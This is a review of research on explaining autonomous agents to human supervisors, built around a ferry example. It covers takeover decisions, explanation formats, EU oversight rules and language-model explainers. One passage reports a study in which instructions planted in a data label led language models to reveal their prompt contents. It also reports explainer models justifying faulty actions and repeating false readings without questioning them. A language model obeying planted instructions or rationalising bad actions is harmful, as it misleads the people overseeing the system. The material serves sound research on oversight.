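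Shortening a forecast can remove rare but serious events. Towers used a language model to summarise the charts and instructed it to ignore rewards close to zero, because in these games they were mostly noise. In safety-critical work, a small expected reward can represent a rare disaster. A 0.5% chance of a close pass with a 100-point penalty appears as −0.5, which is easy to overlook beside a reward of 50 for reaching the harbour. A safer summary would list serious events separately, however unlikely, and leave out routine penalties, such as those for time.

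Showing only how the forecasts for two actions differ would also save space. In the Seaquest example, the two forecasts differed only briefly, so the explanation could have been a single sentence about how waiting would delay the reward. But this works only if the comparison is with the action the officer had in mind.

### Reading a plan to fit a belief

Two people can read the detour's forecast and each become more certain of opposite views about the ferry. An officer who distrusts it can notice the losses in the first two steps, while a colleague who trusts it can notice the 13 at the end.

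Neither of them should find the total persuasive, because the agent always picks the action with the highest total. Like the ship planner's explanations, the comparison will favour the agent's choice even if a faulty sensor has inflated the last reward.

The individual steps are more useful, because she can check them as they happen. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is faulty, and the forecast is that a cargo ship will clear the channel within two minutes. Suppose such forecasts come true 90% of the time for a sound agent and 30% of the time for a faulty one. By Bayes' rule, her estimate that the agent is faulty should fall to about 13% if the ship clears the channel in time and rise to 75% if it doesn't.

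A saliency map can't be tested this way because it contains no prediction. But the test requires the officer to note the prediction beforehand and accept the result, and someone who is sure the ferry is faulty may dismiss a correct forecast as luck. None of these studies tested whether people check forecasts in this way. A display designed for such checks would have to name events the officer can see herself, such as a cargo ship leaving the channel, rather than the number of points the agent has earned, which she can't see.

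## Deciding when to take over from an agent

An officer who can see what the ferry's agent expects still has to decide whether to take the controls. The right choice depends on how likely the agent is to be failing and on what happens after she takes over, because she will eventually hand control back.

### A model of temporary takeover

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) formally models the decision to take over from an agent. At each step, a human sees the current situation and either leaves the agent in control or takes over for a fixed number of steps, h, after which the agent resumes control. Each takeover carries a penalty, c.

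The human and the agent each follow a fixed policy, and either policy may be flawed. The model also allows both policies to be good but pursue different aims, since designers find it hard to write rewards that match what people want. A supervisor may therefore disagree with an agent whose policy isn't flawed.

If every quantity in the model is known, there is a best rule for taking over. Menkes and colleagues leave the solution to future work, but the comparison at each step is easy to write down if distant rewards count in full:

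taking over = human's expected reward for h steps + value of the situation she hands back − c

leaving the agent in control = agent's expected reward for this step + value of the next situation

The value of a situation is the total expected reward from then on if the human makes the best choices about later takeovers. Suppose a faulty sensor is causing the agent to steer the ferry towards shallow water. If the officer takes over for one minute, the agent may simply turn back towards the shallows when it resumes, so she has incurred the penalty c for very little benefit. A ten-minute takeover might get the ferry past the danger. Waiting also has some value, because she can still take over a minute later if there is room.

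In practice the supervisor doesn't know the agent's policy, so the researchers divide the problem into two phases. She first learns how the agent behaves by watching a few episodes selected from many simulated ones, and then she supervises it. The researchers chose this global explanation because a supervisor may not have time to read a local one in each situation before deciding whether to take over.

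### Choosing which episodes to show

Showing a supervisor typical episodes can waste their attention. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. This may happen often, but it affects neither safety nor travel time, so knowing about it doesn't help the supervisor decide when to take over.

They propose three ways to score a selection. Two of them train several networks to estimate the agent's Q-values from the selected episodes alone, then measure how much the networks disagree with one another or how far their average is from estimates based on all the episodes. The third trains a simple classifier on the selected episodes and tests how well it predicts the agent's actions in episodes it has not seen:

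score = average of log P(agent's action | situation)

Trying every possible selection would take far too long, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines parts of the best ones found so far.

The researchers tested only the third score on people. It rewards a selection for predicting the agent's behavior everywhere, including on empty roads, so it doesn't solve the problem in their example.

The test used a simulated car with a deliberate flaw. In three of four lanes the car followed a well-trained policy, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude one that either only accelerated or only slowed down. The 160 participants watched five episodes with either high or low scores. Then, from each of ten pairs of paused driving scenes, they chose the scene in which they would take over. Five pairs had a correct answer. People who had watched the high-scoring episodes chose correctly more often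 (p = 0.02).

This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than supervising an agent. Participants knew they had to take over in one of the two scenes, so the study couldn't measure how often they would interrupt a sound agent or ignore a failing one. They never drove the car, and there was no comparison group that watched no episodes. In an earlier pilot, participants who saw a crash in the summary tended to associate the agent with other crashes, regardless of its speed and lane changes. A single dramatic clip could make the ferry's officer fixate in the same way.

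### When a surprise justifies taking over

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a misreading can matter. Suppose 5% of the ferry's surprising actions are faults. Missing a fault costs 10, an unnecessary takeover costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of a fault, then:

expected cost of leaving the agent in control = 10 × p

expected cost of taking over = 1 × (1 − p)

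The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%. The officer should take over above that level and hold back below it. With a surprise alone, p is 5%, which isn't enough to justify taking over.

She now looks at a saliency map with a bright patch on the cargo ship. The patch is equally likely whether the agent is sound or faulty, so her estimate of the chance of a fault should stay at 5%. But because she already suspects a fault, she judges the patch to be three times more likely if the agent is faulty. Her odds of a fault rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%, and she wrongly takes over. Any good reason for her suspicion should already be included in the 5%, so she counts it twice when she lets it affect how she reads the map.

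Suppose the display also shows the path the agent intends to follow. A sound agent plans a path that returns to the original route 80% of the time, and a faulty one does so 10% of the time. If the path returns, the odds of a fault fall to one-eighth of what they were and the probability falls from 5% to under 1%, which gives her a reason to hold back. A path that doesn't return is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, times as likely to come from a faulty agent as from a sound one. It raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 19%, which gives her a reason to take over.

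Over 1,000 surprising actions, of which 50 are faults, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Missed faults | Unnecessary takeovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take over | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Misread the map and always take over | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Take over only if the path doesn't return | 5 | 190 | 240 |

Even with the best approach, about four in five takeovers are unnecessary. They are still good decisions, because missing a fault is ten times as bad as taking over unnecessarily. The officer would seem to be doing badly if she were judged only by how many of her takeovers were needed.

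The path could also keep the officer who misread the map from making the wrong decision. If she starts at 14% and interprets a returning path correctly, she ends at about 2% and leaves the agent alone. She would decide wrongly only if she gave the path almost no weight.

These results depend on the kind of faults the agent has. If its radar detects a ship that isn't there, the agent may plan a detour around it and back to the route, just as a sound agent would around a real ship. Suppose half of all faults are of this kind, and 80% of those produce a path that returns to the route. The officer who relies on the path then misses about 22 faults instead of 5, and the total cost rises from 240 to 415, only slightly better than never taking over. To catch these faults, she would need to check the radar picture against what she can see from the bridge.

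The threshold also depends on how bad a missed fault would be. If that harm were rated 30 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 3%, and she should take over at every surprise unless she had evidence that the agent was sound. Misreading the map would then not matter, because it would push her towards a decision that was already right.

### Local and global explanations of risk

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people understand a learned agent better from local explanations, a global explanation or both. The agents steered towards a goal in a simulation while avoiding obstacles and walls.

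The local explanation consists of two numbers for a given moment. One is the ordinary Q-value for the task. The other is a separate estimate of future safety violations:

Q_risk = expected total of future safety costs, with later ones discounted

The researchers train a network to estimate Q_risk from observations of the agent, so they don't need access to its internals. The global explanation is a graph of groups of similar situations, with arrows showing the agent's actions and the probability of each move between groups. The combined version adds the two numbers to each group and, for some agents, labels each arrow as a task decision or a safety decision.

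The study had 270 participants, 30 in each of nine conditions that combined three types of explanation with three ways of protecting the agent. An attacker forced the agent to take harmful actions in risky situations. Participants answered questions about the agent without protection (unsafe) and with it (safe). The questions asked what it would probably do in a high-risk situation, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

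| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Local explanations did worst, especially for the unsafe agents, which a supervisor most needs to understand. For those agents, the combined version did no better than the global graph alone. The difference on safe agents was small, and Shefin and colleagues report no significance test for it, yet they conclude that the combined version is the most effective.

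That difference is also uncertain because two of their tables are inconsistent. In the breakdown by protection method, people with global explanations scored 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which averages 64.5%, not the 73.7% in the other table. The combined version's advantage on safe agents could therefore be about 4 points or about 13.

Participants also had to choose which of two agents was safer under the same attack. Averaged over the protection methods, 70% chose correctly with local explanations, 84% with global ones and 81% with both. With one protection method, only 40% of those who saw local explanations chose correctly, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the global explanations helped because their graphs ran from start to goal, showing whether the agent succeeded. A supervisor deciding whether to take over doesn't yet know the outcome, and the study didn't ask participants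 to make that decision.

The graphs were not very faithful. They predicted 63% of the agent's actions when there was no attack, 43% under attack, and about a third for the protected agents. Their risk estimates were off by 33% to 63%, depending on the agent. People can evidently get a useful general picture from a rough graph, but an officer who relied on it to predict the next turn would often be wrong.

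### Searching for what sets off a fault

An officer who watches episodes that somebody else selected can't look for cases that would prove her wrong. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that lets people search for such cases. The user uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and what should happen or stay the same in between. For example, she can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software translates her request into a logical formula, searches recordings of the agent and plays the matching clips.

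In the first study, most laypeople learned to use the menus. In the second, 13 graduate students investigated a simulated car controlled by two learned policies. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. The students first saw two clips of the change and suggested what had triggered it. They then tested their ideas, eight by using the search tool and five by watching clips that an algorithm had selected as important.

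Six of the eight searchers changed their explanation, and four of those six improved it. In the end, four of the eight searchers found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five people who watched selected clips. Three of those five had the right answer but gave it up for one that was only partly right.

One searcher suspected that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2, but thought that being above a car in any lane might be enough. The student tested this by asking for clips of the car above another one with no lane specified, then setting the start and end lanes to rule out lane 2. Wason's students would have needed a similar test to discover that their number rule was too narrow. People who watched selected clips often knew what evidence they needed but couldn't ask for it. One said that even 100 more videos would not help, because the task was to refute an idea.

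Even with a search tool, one participant became more confident in a partly correct answer, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. People can use such a tool to collect examples that fit their theory as easily as examples that might contradict it.

The groups were too small to show that searching works better. Four of the five people who watched selected clips included the correct trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight searchers, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants could also get partial credit at first for naming the right trigger among several guesses, but could give only one final answer.

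A search takes minutes, so the ferry's officer would have to run it before a voyage. She could ask for every recorded turn near small boats to test her belief that the agent reacts only to large ships. If the search found nothing, she still couldn't be sure, because the recordings may not include a rare fault.

### Testing whether people understand an agent

The studies so far tested understanding in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend judging explanations by what people can do with them, and describe three kinds of prediction that researchers can mark as right or wrong.

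| Test | Question about the ferry | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it turn right or hold course? | Reveals little about a long plan |
| Sub-goal | Is it trying to pass behind the cargo ship? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Goal | Does it care more about time or about keeping its distance? | Researchers must train several agents with different goals |

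To test next-action prediction, researchers show people a situation and an explanation, then ask which action the agent's policy will choose. They can also ask for the next several actions. The test is easy to mark, but people may guess correctly by chance when there are only two or three options. The Ms Pacman survey by Towers and colleagues tested goal prediction.

A sub-goal covers the next few actions, which is close to what the officer needs to know. But an agent may not represent sub-goals internally, so researchers usually have to label them by hand. If they label the ferry's turn as "avoiding the cargo ship", they will mark an officer wrong for saying that the ferry is making room to pass the fishing boat, even if she understands the agent better than they do.

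Each test also limits which explanations researchers can compare. An explanation that includes the next action reveals the answer to the first test, and one that includes the goal reveals the answer to the last. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation, because some participants may do well just by knowing the game or the road.

None of these tests measures whether a person intervenes at the right time. An officer might correctly predict that the ferry will turn right and still mistake the turn for a fault. To measure when people intervene, researchers would have to mix faulty actions with sound but surprising ones and count missed and unnecessary interventions separately.

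### Liking an explanation and using it

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was useful instead of testing whether they can use it. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) did both in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, and the results conflicted.

The 231 online participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a small decision tree from a collection that people had specified, rather than a learned policy. Each participant received the whole policy in one of four formats: a diagram of the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a short computer program. All four were completely faithful to the policy and contained the same information.

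Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers combined these into a score:

score = (confidence in right answers − confidence in wrong answers, with the explanation) − (the same difference without it)

This formula penalises an explanation that makes people more confident in wrong answers. People who saw the tree improved more on this score than people who saw the simplified text, and they answered more questions correctly than people who saw either kind of text. Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree.

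The decision tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with little computer-science experience. This matters for a ship's officer or a doctor, who may be an expert in the work but never have read a decision tree. One participant who received the program complained that it caused "second guess[ing]" instead of reassurance.

First impressions also affected people's attitudes. Half the participants first watched a video of the car crashing, and the other half first watched it reach the finish line, although the policy was the same. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the agent but were no worse at predicting what it would do. Similarly, an officer who has seen the ferry make one bad turn might think less of the ferry without being any better at recognising its next bad turn.

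### How much time there is

The calculation about the ferry assumed that the officer had time to weigh the evidence. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, measured how people's decisions change when time runs short. They first asked 315 people to rate the outcomes of driving decisions on a 21-point scale. For avoiding a collision, the average ratings were:

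| | System advised avoiding | System advised not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver avoids** | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| **Driver does not avoid** | −3.96 | 2.77 |

People saw avoiding against the system's advice as roughly neutral, but ignoring a warning as clearly bad. The researchers then calculated the expected gain of each decision from the system's accuracy, p:

expected gain = p × rating if the advice is right + (1 − p) × rating if it is wrong

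By this formula, a driver who is told that evasive action is unnecessary should take it anyway if the chance that the system is wrong exceeds about 21%. This threshold is like the ferry officer's 9%, but it is based on people's own ratings instead of invented penalties.

In the main experiments, people sat at a driving simulator and pressed a key to accept or reject advice about collisions, overtaking and routes. The researchers had decided in advance when the advice would be wrong, so no real agent was involved. With no time limit, people took about 3.5 seconds on average, and their decisions were worth 15% less than the best possible ones. In another experiment with 54 people, in which the advice was right 90% of the time, the shortfall grew as time ran out:

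| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best decisions |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |

When people had half a second to respond, they followed the system more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two. One participant said they only had time to press the key for whatever the voice had suggested. An explanation that takes five seconds to read would be useless under this time pressure.

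Zhang and colleagues also tried voice alarms that became more urgent the further people's decisions were likely to fall short of the best ones. In a test with only eight people, the alarms seemed to improve decisions but also to increase mental effort.

Taking the wheel is also much harder than pressing a key. A driver who has been doing something else may not know where the other cars are, and an officer may take the controls halfway through a turn that she doesn't understand. If taking over prevents only half the harm from a fault because it comes too late, the officer's threshold rises from 9% to about 17%. If the handover is also risky enough to raise the harm of an unnecessary takeover from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 37.5%. She should then leave the agent in control even when its path doesn't return to the route.

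Software can react faster than a person. Shefin and colleagues added a "shield" that replaces the agent's action with one from a separate safety policy whenever Q_risk exceeds a set limit. Agents with this kind of protection were safer under attack than the unprotected one. But if the risk estimate is poor, a shield can override sound actions or miss faults without anyone noticing.

### Smaller ways to intervene

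Taking full control is only one way to intervene. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes several temporary interventions, using the example of a car that parks itself. A driver who sees children approaching can pause the car and let it continue once they have passed. If the car is about to roll over tree roots, she can steer for a while or tell it to keep further from obstacles this time. After each intervention, the car resumes on its own.

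On the ferry, the officer might ask the agent to pass the cargo ship at a greater distance instead of taking the controls herself. If an unnecessary request causes a loss of 0.2 rather than 1, and a request would still prevent the harm from a fault, her threshold falls from 9% to about 2%. She could then reasonably make the request after any surprising turn. Making requests would reduce the harm from her misreadings, even if it didn't correct them.

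Herrmann argues that an interface should show people what they can change, let them start and end an intervention easily, and make it obvious when the automatic system has resumed. He also wants people to know why the system is performing poorly. A car may come too close to a tree because a camera is dirty or because its software ignores roots, and a driver who knows which can choose a better response. If people have to step in repeatedly, he says, the organisation should change the system instead.

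Herrmann also suggests that people can learn from interventions. If a spare pump is ready, a plant operator might ignore a pump warning to find out whether the warning was right. An officer can't take that risk with a cargo ship, but the ferry's software could simulate the turn she cancelled and show her afterwards how it would probably have ended. Herrmann's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't report tests of whether such interfaces reduce unnecessary interventions.

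### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. It is mainly a duty on the companies that provide them. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, in a way that suits its risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

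- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

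These rules don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 2 of the Act leaves most regulation of ships' equipment, aircraft and cars to their own safety laws. Article 14 would therefore not directly bind the maker of the ferry's agent, although the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

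Article 14 names automation bias but not confirmation bias. Training based only on its wording could teach an officer to be suspicious of the agent without teaching her to question that suspicion. The article also does not require anyone to test whether she can tell a faulty turn from a sound one that surprises her.

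## Explanations written by language models

Tambwekar and Gombolay's highway study showed that many people find a short text about an agent more useful than a diagram of its policy. Language models can write such text about almost any agent. A language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, called the prompt. Its training doesn't provide information about why a particular agent acted as it did, so researchers have to put evidence about the agent into the prompt.

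### From a decision tree to a paragraph

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced an explanation method that needs only a record of the situations an agent faced and the actions it took. The researchers tested it on a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues any victims. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported further tests, including search-and-rescue tests in which the agents followed hand-written rules instead of learned policies, so the researchers knew the real reason for every action.

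The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train a decision tree to imitate the agent. It learns from situations that the agent reaches and from those that the tree itself reaches when it is in control.
2. To explain an action, software follows the tree from top to bottom and lists every condition along the path, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble".
3. The language model receives a prompt with the rules of the task, advice on how to read the list, three worked examples by a human expert, and the list and action to explain.

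One worked example lists 32 conditions. The expert's explanation gives a single reason for the engineer's move east, which is that a room in that direction contains rubble. It omits another room on the list that also contains rubble.

The trees chose the same action as the search-and-rescue agents 83% to 100% of the time. The system writes an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action, but they can choose it for different reasons. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees the explanation matches how the agent decided.

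The path is still useful because it shows what the agent ignored. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble, and their paths consisted mostly of checks on whether rooms had been explored. Others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. The researchers picked situations where both kinds of agent would make the same move, and checked whether explanations by the language model GPT-4 identified the right strategy.

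| Evidence about the agent in the prompt | Correct when the agent cleared rubble at once | Correct when the agent explored first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of the agent's other actions | 60% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 explanations, but the pattern is striking. Without the path, GPT-4 described what a sensible rescuer would do, whichever agent it was explaining. People who watched the strategy game in Anderson and colleagues' study made the same kind of mistake when they predicted the agent's attacks.

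### Errors that readers didn't mind

In the 2023 study, 40 people compared pairs of explanations and gave 1,106 answers about which was more helpful. They could also see what the agent did next. They preferred explanations based on the path to explanations based on a sample of actions and to a plain list of the path's conditions. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to those based on the path.

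About half of the sample-based explanations contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that readers' preference for the path-based explanations was not significantly stronger when the sample-based ones contained these errors than when they were accurate. They suggest that readers either didn't notice the errors or didn't find the explanations less helpful because of them.

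The 2025 study had 29 participants, mostly university students, and its results were less favourable to the method. This time people clearly preferred the human expert's explanations, and had no significant preference for path-based explanations over sample-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they still rated it at least as highly as the other one because it could have been true of a different agent. A ship's officer who judged explanations this way would accept a plausible explanation even if it didn't fit the agent on their own ferry.

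In a smaller test from 2023, ten people could question the language model for five minutes after reading its explanation. Most of them seem to have assumed, like GPT-4, that the agent would clear rubble at once. They found the conversation helpful when the agent surprised them by exploring first, but not when it did what they expected. This is encouraging, because supervisors most need help when an agent surprises them. But they sometimes asked what the agent would have done in a different situation, and the method doesn't rerun the agent to check the language model's answers.

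### Predicting the next move

In the 2025 study, participants also predicted the agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. They did significantly better with path-based explanations than with sample-based ones, with the plain list of conditions, or with no explanation. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper reports two different odds ratios for the comparison with no explanation, about 4 in the main text and about 14 in the appendix. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, an odds ratio of 4 means being right 80% of the time, and 14 means 93%.

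The instructions may have inflated this result, because they told participants to predict the action "based on the explanation provided". Participants who followed a correct explanation would do well even if they didn't understand the agent. Path-based and human-written explanations led to similar accuracy, but participants' answers differed between the two in only 16 cases, too few to show that the two types are equally good.

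Invented facts in the explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's predictions. Participants also marked anything they thought was wrong, and their marks were not significantly related to the real errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented facts. They may well be right, but their data are too imprecise to confirm it. The odds of marking an explanation as wrong were 1.6 times as high when it contained a real error, but given the large standard error they report, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10. The tutorial had also warned participants that explanations might be wrong, so they were probably more alert than ordinary readers.

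Another weakness of the path is that it covers only the current decision, however well the language model writes it up. This also affected the language model's own predictions. When an agent that cleared rubble immediately was about to complete its current goal, GPT-4 predicted the following action correctly only 40% of the time using the path, compared with 75% using a sample of actions.

### An explainer for an energy-grid agent

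In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tried to make explainers fail. Their agent keeps an explicit estimate of electricity demand in Germany, based on hourly readings, and plans small changes in generation. It is a planner, not a policy learned by reinforcement learning. At each step, a language model received the agent's old and new estimates, the latest reading, a forecast and the chosen action. The prompt asked for one sentence on why the agent chose that action, with a focus on practical implications, "not the math".

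The researchers tested three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini) with three triggers:

| Trigger | Type of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readings 600 megawatts too high for ten steps | Repeating a false picture of demand without questioning it | None of 30 explanations raised a concern |
| The agent changes generation in the wrong direction | Justifying a bad action | 16, 16 and 19 of 20 bad actions justified |
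| An attacker writes instructions into the label that gives a reading's source | Obeying text that should only be data | All three models revealed contents of the prompt |

The false readings gradually pushed the agent's estimate up by 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. At the last false reading, GPT-4o described the agent's response as routine. The description was faithful to the agent's estimate, which was wrong.

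The explainers may have had little chance of detecting the false readings. They saw one step at a time, and after several false readings the agent's previous estimate was also too high, so the next false reading hardly stood out. The shift was also only slightly larger than the agent's usual error of 403 megawatts. Raval and colleagues did not try larger shifts or check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught this one, so they describe the result as a single data point, not proof of a general inability to detect false readings.

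The 80% to 95% rate in the second result applies only to explanations of bad actions. An action counted as bad if it went against the next change in demand and the planner's next-best option went the other way. In one example, the latest reading was 49,840 megawatts, the forecast was 50,210 and the agent cut generation. Claude 3 Opus wrote that the agent expected demand to be lower than current generation. The prompt contained no figure for current generation, and its forecast pointed to rising demand.

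Suppose an explainer on the ferry gave a convincing justification for every sound turn and for 85% of faulty ones, the average rate for bad actions here. An officer who thought there was a 5% chance of a fault should lower her estimate only to about 4.3% after reading such a justification, but she could easily lower it much further.

The prompt may be part of the cause, because asking why an agent chose an action assumes that it had a good reason. The researchers reply that real systems are likely to use this wording, but they did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. They also did not record how they selected the 20 bad actions for each model, all of which came from about eight days of data. Even under normal conditions, GPT-4o's explanations scored only 66% and Claude's 78% on a combined measure of quality, so the explanations were already unreliable before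 the triggers made them worse.

The evidence for the third failure is the weakest. Four of the five types of attack succeeded against Gemini, two against Claude and one against GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't report how many attempts these results are based on, and some of the results differ between its table and its chart.

No operators took part in the study by Raval and colleagues, who acknowledge that much of their argument depends on the assumption that a well-written but wrong account would mislead its reader. They suggest that even a study of about ten people trying to spot the corrupted accounts would help. They also propose several remedies, such as giving the explainer an independent estimate of demand or making it compare the chosen action with the next-best one, but tested none of them.

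### Would prose mislead people more than a chart?

Fluent prose may strengthen confirmation bias more than a chart does. This is conjecture, because none of these studies recorded people's prior beliefs and then gave some of them prose and others a chart.

Written explanations may mislead readers partly because they state a purpose, which a saliency map leaves out. If the officer already thinks the ferry overreacts to large ships, she may take a sentence such as "the ferry turned early to stay well clear of the cargo ship" as confirmation. The sentence also hides whatever the writer left out, as the expert's explanation hid most of the 32 conditions. A saliency map would at least show her the fainter patch on the fishing boat.

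The language model's explanation may also rest on the same assumptions the reader makes. Both GPT-4 and the people in the 2023 study predicted that the engineer would clear rubble at once. When a language model fills a gap with the most natural story, an expert will often already have that story in mind, so the agreement will look like independent support. Follow-up questions could make this worse if the officer asks only about the cargo ship.

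*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Han and colleagues suggesting that lay people's trust depends on how accurately an explanation represents the model, whereas experts' trust depends on how well it matches what they already know. If so, an explainer that produced the most plausible story would appeal most to experts, the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes. This applies to explanations of any kind, not just prose.

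The conjecture could also be wrong. People can read what they like into a vague chart, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study made up stories even about scrambled ones, but a clear sentence can contradict what the reader believes. If the officer read that the ferry would have held course without the fishing boat, she would struggle to read that as support for her theory about large ships. A fair test would give people a chart and a passage with the same content, some of it contradicting what they already believed, and count how often each led them to stop a sound agent or leave a faulty one alone.

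### When the agent is a language model

Some agents are language models that carry out a task by writing a plan, using tools such as a booking system, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Their written reasoning looks like an explanation, but Zhu and colleagues warn that it may be persuasive without reflecting what produced the action.

They also argue that explaining single steps cannot account for a failed sequence of steps. In their example, an agent misreads something at one step. The error limits its reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool four steps later and causes a visible failure seven steps later. An explanation of the last step might be accurate and still miss the cause.

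Zhu and colleagues think SHAP scores don't solve the problem, because the scores depend on results for groups with some parts missing. Leaving parts out makes sense for the inputs to one prediction, but an agent whose planning depends on its perception can't run without perception, so most groups of its parts have no meaningful score. Zhu and colleagues argue for these points but report no experiment.

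In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of an agent handling 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, checked each record for six types of problem without access to the outcome of the task. One type was losing track of the state of the task, for example by continuing to use a flight date that the customer had since changed.

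| Problem | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions didn't match the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Did not notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents could recover from it or were attempting more complex steps. A supervisor who watched one step at a time might therefore take over because of a harmless tool error but miss an agent gradually losing track, which matters more.

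These figures need caution because they fit 19 failures and 31 successes, while the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28. With six types of problem and only 50 runs, a gap of this size in one type could be due to chance. The marks are also one language model's judgment of another, and they show which problems accompany failure but not whether those problems cause it.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that feature attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in such agents. They tested it on a program that classifies job advertisements and on the table of marked problems from the airline runs. They did not produce attributions for the airline agent's individual steps and compare them with the full records. Their study gives some reason to think full records are useful, but the case against step-by-step explanations still depends mainly on the argument that errors can take several steps to appear.

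### Asking a simulator before explaining

A language model can also gather evidence before it writes. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present a system called AXIS that lets a language model put questions to a driving simulator. It has four commands:

- **Add:** put another vehicle on the road.
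- **Remove:** take a vehicle away and run the scene again.
- **What if:** make a vehicle do something else from a certain moment.
- **What:** look up what a vehicle was doing at a certain moment.

When a user asks about a car's behaviour, the language model receives a text description of the scene. It picks a command, the simulator runs it, and software turns the result into text, including effects on measures such as travel time. The language model then writes a provisional explanation and picks another command. It stops when it has enough information or reaches a set number of rounds, and combines everything into a final answer.

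In one example, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. In the simulator, a second car was merging into the first car's lane. If the second car is removed, the first stays in its lane. If the second car is present but the first is forced to stay in its lane, safety and efficiency fall. A third car was giving way and had no influence. The final explanation is that the second car's lane change blocked the first car's path and slowed it down.

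This is close to what Atrey and colleagues did when they moved the wall in Breakout, and it could give the ferry's officer the test she lacks. If the ferry still turned with the cargo ship removed but held course with the fishing boat removed, that would be evidence against her theory about large ships. The explanation can also cover many steps, because the simulator runs each alternative to the end.

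AXIS needs a simulator that predicts how every vehicle would react. The cars in the tests used planners, not learned policies, and drove on a simple two-dimensional map. A harbour full of human-steered boats would be much harder to simulate. The simulator could also repeat the agent's mistakes. If a ferry turned because its radar detected a ship that wasn't there, and the simulator used the same data, removing that ship from the simulation would cancel the turn. AXIS would then name the ship as the cause, which would correctly explain the ferry's decision even though the ship didn't exist.

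Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, some of which included irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. Compared with simpler methods, AXIS raised scores for the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% with all five models and improved predictions of where the car was heading by 23% with four. Results were better or about the same for predictions of the car's next action with four models, and for preference ratings with three.

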